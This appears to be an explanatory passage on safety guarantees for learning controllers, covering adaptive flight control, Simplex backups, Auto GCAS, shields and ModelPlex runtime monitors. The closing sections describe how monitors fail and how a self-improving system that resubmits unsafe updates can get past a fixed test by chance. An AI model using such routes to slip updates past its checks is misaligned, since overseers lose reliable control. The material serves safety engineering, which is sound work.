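The theorem covers only the old lake. The program learned to cross the new lake, but the proof does not ensure that it avoids the holes there. If a system is learning because its surroundings have changed, the guarantee may concern hazards that no longer exist. In one of the ten runs, the retrained program stayed safe on the old lake but no longer reached its goal there. The method also needs a complete list of dangerous situations, which is feasible for a lake of 16 squares but not for a camera on a city street.

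### Bounded error while a controller adapts

Adaptive flight control has a different kind of guarantee, which covers all the values the parameters take during flight. Let *e* be the difference between an aircraft's desired and actual roll rate. An adjustable weight *w* multiplies a signal *s* to produce a correction, and *w*\* is the unknown value that would compensate exactly for the damage. In the simplest case, the error changes at the rate

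−*ke* + (*w*\* − *w*)*s*,

where *k* is the strength of the ordinary controller. The designer makes *w* change at the rate *Ges*, where *G* sets the speed of learning. Now consider the quantity

*V* = *e*² + (*w*\* − *w*)²/*G*.

The rate of change of *V* is 2*e*(−*ke* + (*w*\* − *w*)*s*) − 2(*w*\* − *w*)*es*. The terms containing *w*\* cancel and leave −2*ke*², which is never positive. *V* therefore never grows, so the error and the weight both stay bounded. If the error starts at zero, it can never exceed the initial error in the weight divided by √*G*.

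Engineers call *V* a Lyapunov function. The states in which *V* is at most its starting value form an invariant, and the designer can prove this without knowing *w*\*. The proof does not show that *w* reaches *w*\*, and it assumes that some fixed *w*\* exists and that corrections take effect without delay.

Starting in 2006, NASA used a heavily modified F-15 to test a more elaborate version, which came with a proof that the error and the weights stay bounded. To imitate damage, engineers locked the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching force and an unwanted roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But the aircraft also tended to oscillate in roll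 because the pilot's corrections fell out of step with its motion.

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues compared this version with a redesign. The pilots' ratings run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and the roll errors come from a manoeuvre in which the pilot banked from side to side.

| Controller, with the stabilator locked | Average pilot rating in close formation flight | Largest roll-rate error |
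|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4 | About 14° per second |
| First adaptive version | 5 | About the same or worse |
| Redesigned version | 3 | 7° per second |

The first version made the aircraft harder to fly even though its error and weights were provably bounded. Burken and colleagues traced the problem to a feedback loop. One input to the network was the ordinary controller's output, which depended on the same error that drove the learning, so the weight on that input grew quickly even when errors were small. Signals between the network and the flight computer also took 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the delay produced errors that increased the weight further. The larger weight strengthened the response and caused oscillations, which increased the error again.

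In the simple proof, faster learning always tightens the limit on the error, but a delay can make fast learning dangerous. The redesign removed the troublesome input, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and shrank unneeded weights. Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more data to rate the first version definitively.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes trials in which engineers made the same aircraft less stable. Adaptation improved its stability margins, but the weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring. In all these trials NASA also limited the size of the weights and ran safety monitors on the flight-critical computer, so safety did not depend on the proof alone.

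### An unverified controller with a verified backup

The Simplex design's guarantee does not depend on the learned controller's parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes the design's parts: a learned controller for normal operation, a verified backup, and a runtime monitor that triggers the switch between them.

The monitor has to hand over control while the backup can still keep the system safe. The car approaching a stop sign at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor hands over only 5 metres before the sign, the car passes the sign at about 7 metres per second, even if the backup brakes as hard as it can.

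Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which the backup provably keeps the system safe. For the car, these are the states that satisfy the invariant from the stop-sign proof, *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*). At each check, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if the car will still be in this set at the next check, whatever the learned controller does in between. This rule is the same as the condition for accelerating in the stop-sign proof. With the figures used there, the backup brakes if the sign is less than 11.4 metres ahead.

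A car's safety proof can depend on the backup controller, the switching rule and the equations of motion. Such a proof stays valid if the learned controller changes during the drive, as long as the car cannot accelerate harder than the model allows. By contrast, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a safety guard validated with one controller holds only for what it was validated on. If engineers have only tested the guard, it may fail when a new controller brings the system into situations the tests never reached.

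The guarantee does not cover how well the car drives. If the learned controller got worse every day, the car would be just as safe, but the backup would take over more often. The reliability bound for a complex system with a simple backup also applies to a learned controller with a backup, provided that the monitor switches to the backup in time.

The US Air Force uses a similar design, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. According to Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system uses the aircraft's position and a terrain map to predict collisions with the ground. It warns the pilot first and, if the pilot doesn't respond, steers the aircraft away and then returns control. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can also override the system.

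The U.S. Air Force reports that tests of the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, the zero-failure bound supports a failure rate below about one in 560. On its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. The laboratory's figures leave out unnecessary takeovers and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they show that it saves lives but not how often it fails.

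### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action a learning program chooses and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. This allows reinforcement learning to continue without every mistake reaching the real machine.

A shield has to check more than the next step. Suppose a car drives towards a wall on a row of squares. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and then moves that many squares. With three free squares ahead and a speed of 2, accelerating takes the car to the last free square without a collision. But its speed is now 3, so it must move at least two squares at the next step and will hit the wall. The shield must block the acceleration. It can allow the car to keep its speed, because one free square then remains, and the car can slow to 1, move into that square and stop.

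Engineers find the unsafe actions by working backwards. They mark the collision states, then mark every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, repeating this second step until they find no more. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. Like Simplex, the shield works however the program's parameters change.

Anisimov and colleagues point out that shields usually require an abstract model of the surroundings and don't make the learned program itself safe. A shield may even hide that the program has lost safe behaviour it had learned, because the machine's behaviour still looks fine. Developers can watch for this loss by recording how often the shield intervenes, but if someone removes the shield, nothing protects against it.

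### Checking that reality still fits the model

All these guarantees depend on a model, which may become inaccurate while the system operates. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns the model used in a proof into a runtime monitor. After each step, the monitor checks whether the change from the previous sensor readings to the new ones is possible under the model. If it isn't, the proof no longer applies to what the system is doing.

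Suppose that, in the model, the stop-sign car slows by at least 5 metres per second squared under full braking. A tenth of a second after braking starts at 10 metres per second, its speed should be at most 9.5. On ice that allows only 2 metres per second squared, the reading is 9.8, and the monitor raises an alarm. Real sensors are less exact. If each reading may be wrong by 0.2 metres per second in either direction, 9.8 is compatible with the model, and the monitor needs a second time step to detect the ice.

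The alarm can come too late, because the backup's proof relies on the same assumption about braking. On this ice the car needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but the switching rule lets it get as close as 11.4 metres to the sign before braking. It would pass the sign at about 7.4 metres per second. Engineers could verify the backup for ice from the start, but the rule would then require 27 metres of stopping room at 10 metres per second, even on dry roads.

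A system can avoid some of this caution by learning which model applies. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) discusses a method by Fulton and Platzer for updating the model and the controller without losing the proof. For example, a car could start with one model for dry roads and another for ice, take only actions that are safe under both, and discard a model when observations contradict it. The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is accurate. If the road is slipperier than either model allows, the car may discard both or rely on a wrong one.

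### Where monitors and backups fail

A monitor usually uses the same sensors as the controller it checks. If the distance reading is always 2 metres too long, the stop-sign car starts braking 9.4 metres from the sign instead of 11.4 and passes it at about 2.4 metres per second. The switching rule works as designed, but its input is wrong. A ModelPlex monitor would not detect the error either, because the measured distance still shrinks at the expected rate between readings. Giving the monitor separate sensors helps, unless the same fog or glare affects both sets.

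A monitor can correctly detect a problem without identifying the right response. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. It could brake earlier in future, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. They add that finding and verifying the right response is difficult. The choice is unusually easy for Auto GCAS, since pulling up takes an aircraft away from the ground. A car in a tunnel or a drone over a crowd may have no manoeuvre that is safe in every case.

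Frequent switching between two controllers can cause harm even if each works well alone. Suppose a vehicle has a position error *p* and a heading error *h*. At each step, one controller changes (*p*, *h*) to (2*h*, 0), and the other changes it to (0, 2*p*). Used alone, either controller removes both errors within two steps. But if they take turns, starting with the second, an error of (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and the error keeps doubling.

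The Simplex rule prevents such growth from breaking the proved requirement, because it keeps the system in the safe set. It doesn't prevent harm that the requirement leaves out. A car that keeps alternating between a learned controller that accelerates and a backup that brakes hard will stop before the sign, but the driver behind may not stop in time. Engineers can keep the backup in control until the car has an extra margin of safety, which reduces the switching but makes the car more cautious.

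### Can a system tell when its own verification has lapsed?

Leahy and colleagues propose that an autonomous system should assess whether changes in its surroundings or its own behaviour have weakened its original verification. It could then warn users that it has become less reliable. To do this, the system needs a record of what its developers verified and under which assumptions, in a form that its software can reason about.

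It also has to distinguish unfamiliar conditions from a model that no longer fits the system, although the two can look alike. A car that meets snow may be outside the conditions its developers designed it for. If its brakes have worn, the road may be ordinary, but the car's model of what it can safely do is wrong. Leahy and colleagues note that current monitors and methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were not designed to detect a model that no longer fits.

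In a more ambitious design, the system would verify itself again by running new simulations or tests, but then someone has to verify the part that does the verifying. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends that a system that revises its own learning procedure be unable to relax the checks on the result. ENPIRE, a robot-learning system the paper describes, already does something similar by giving its coding agents safety and verification services that they cannot modify.

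Keeping the checks fixed is not enough if the system can try again after every failure. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe updates. If a system submits 20 unsafe updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that statistical guarantees depend on controlling how often a system reuses feedback from the same tests. Developers can require stronger evidence after each attempt or use fresh test data, but the system then needs more and more data to justify each change.
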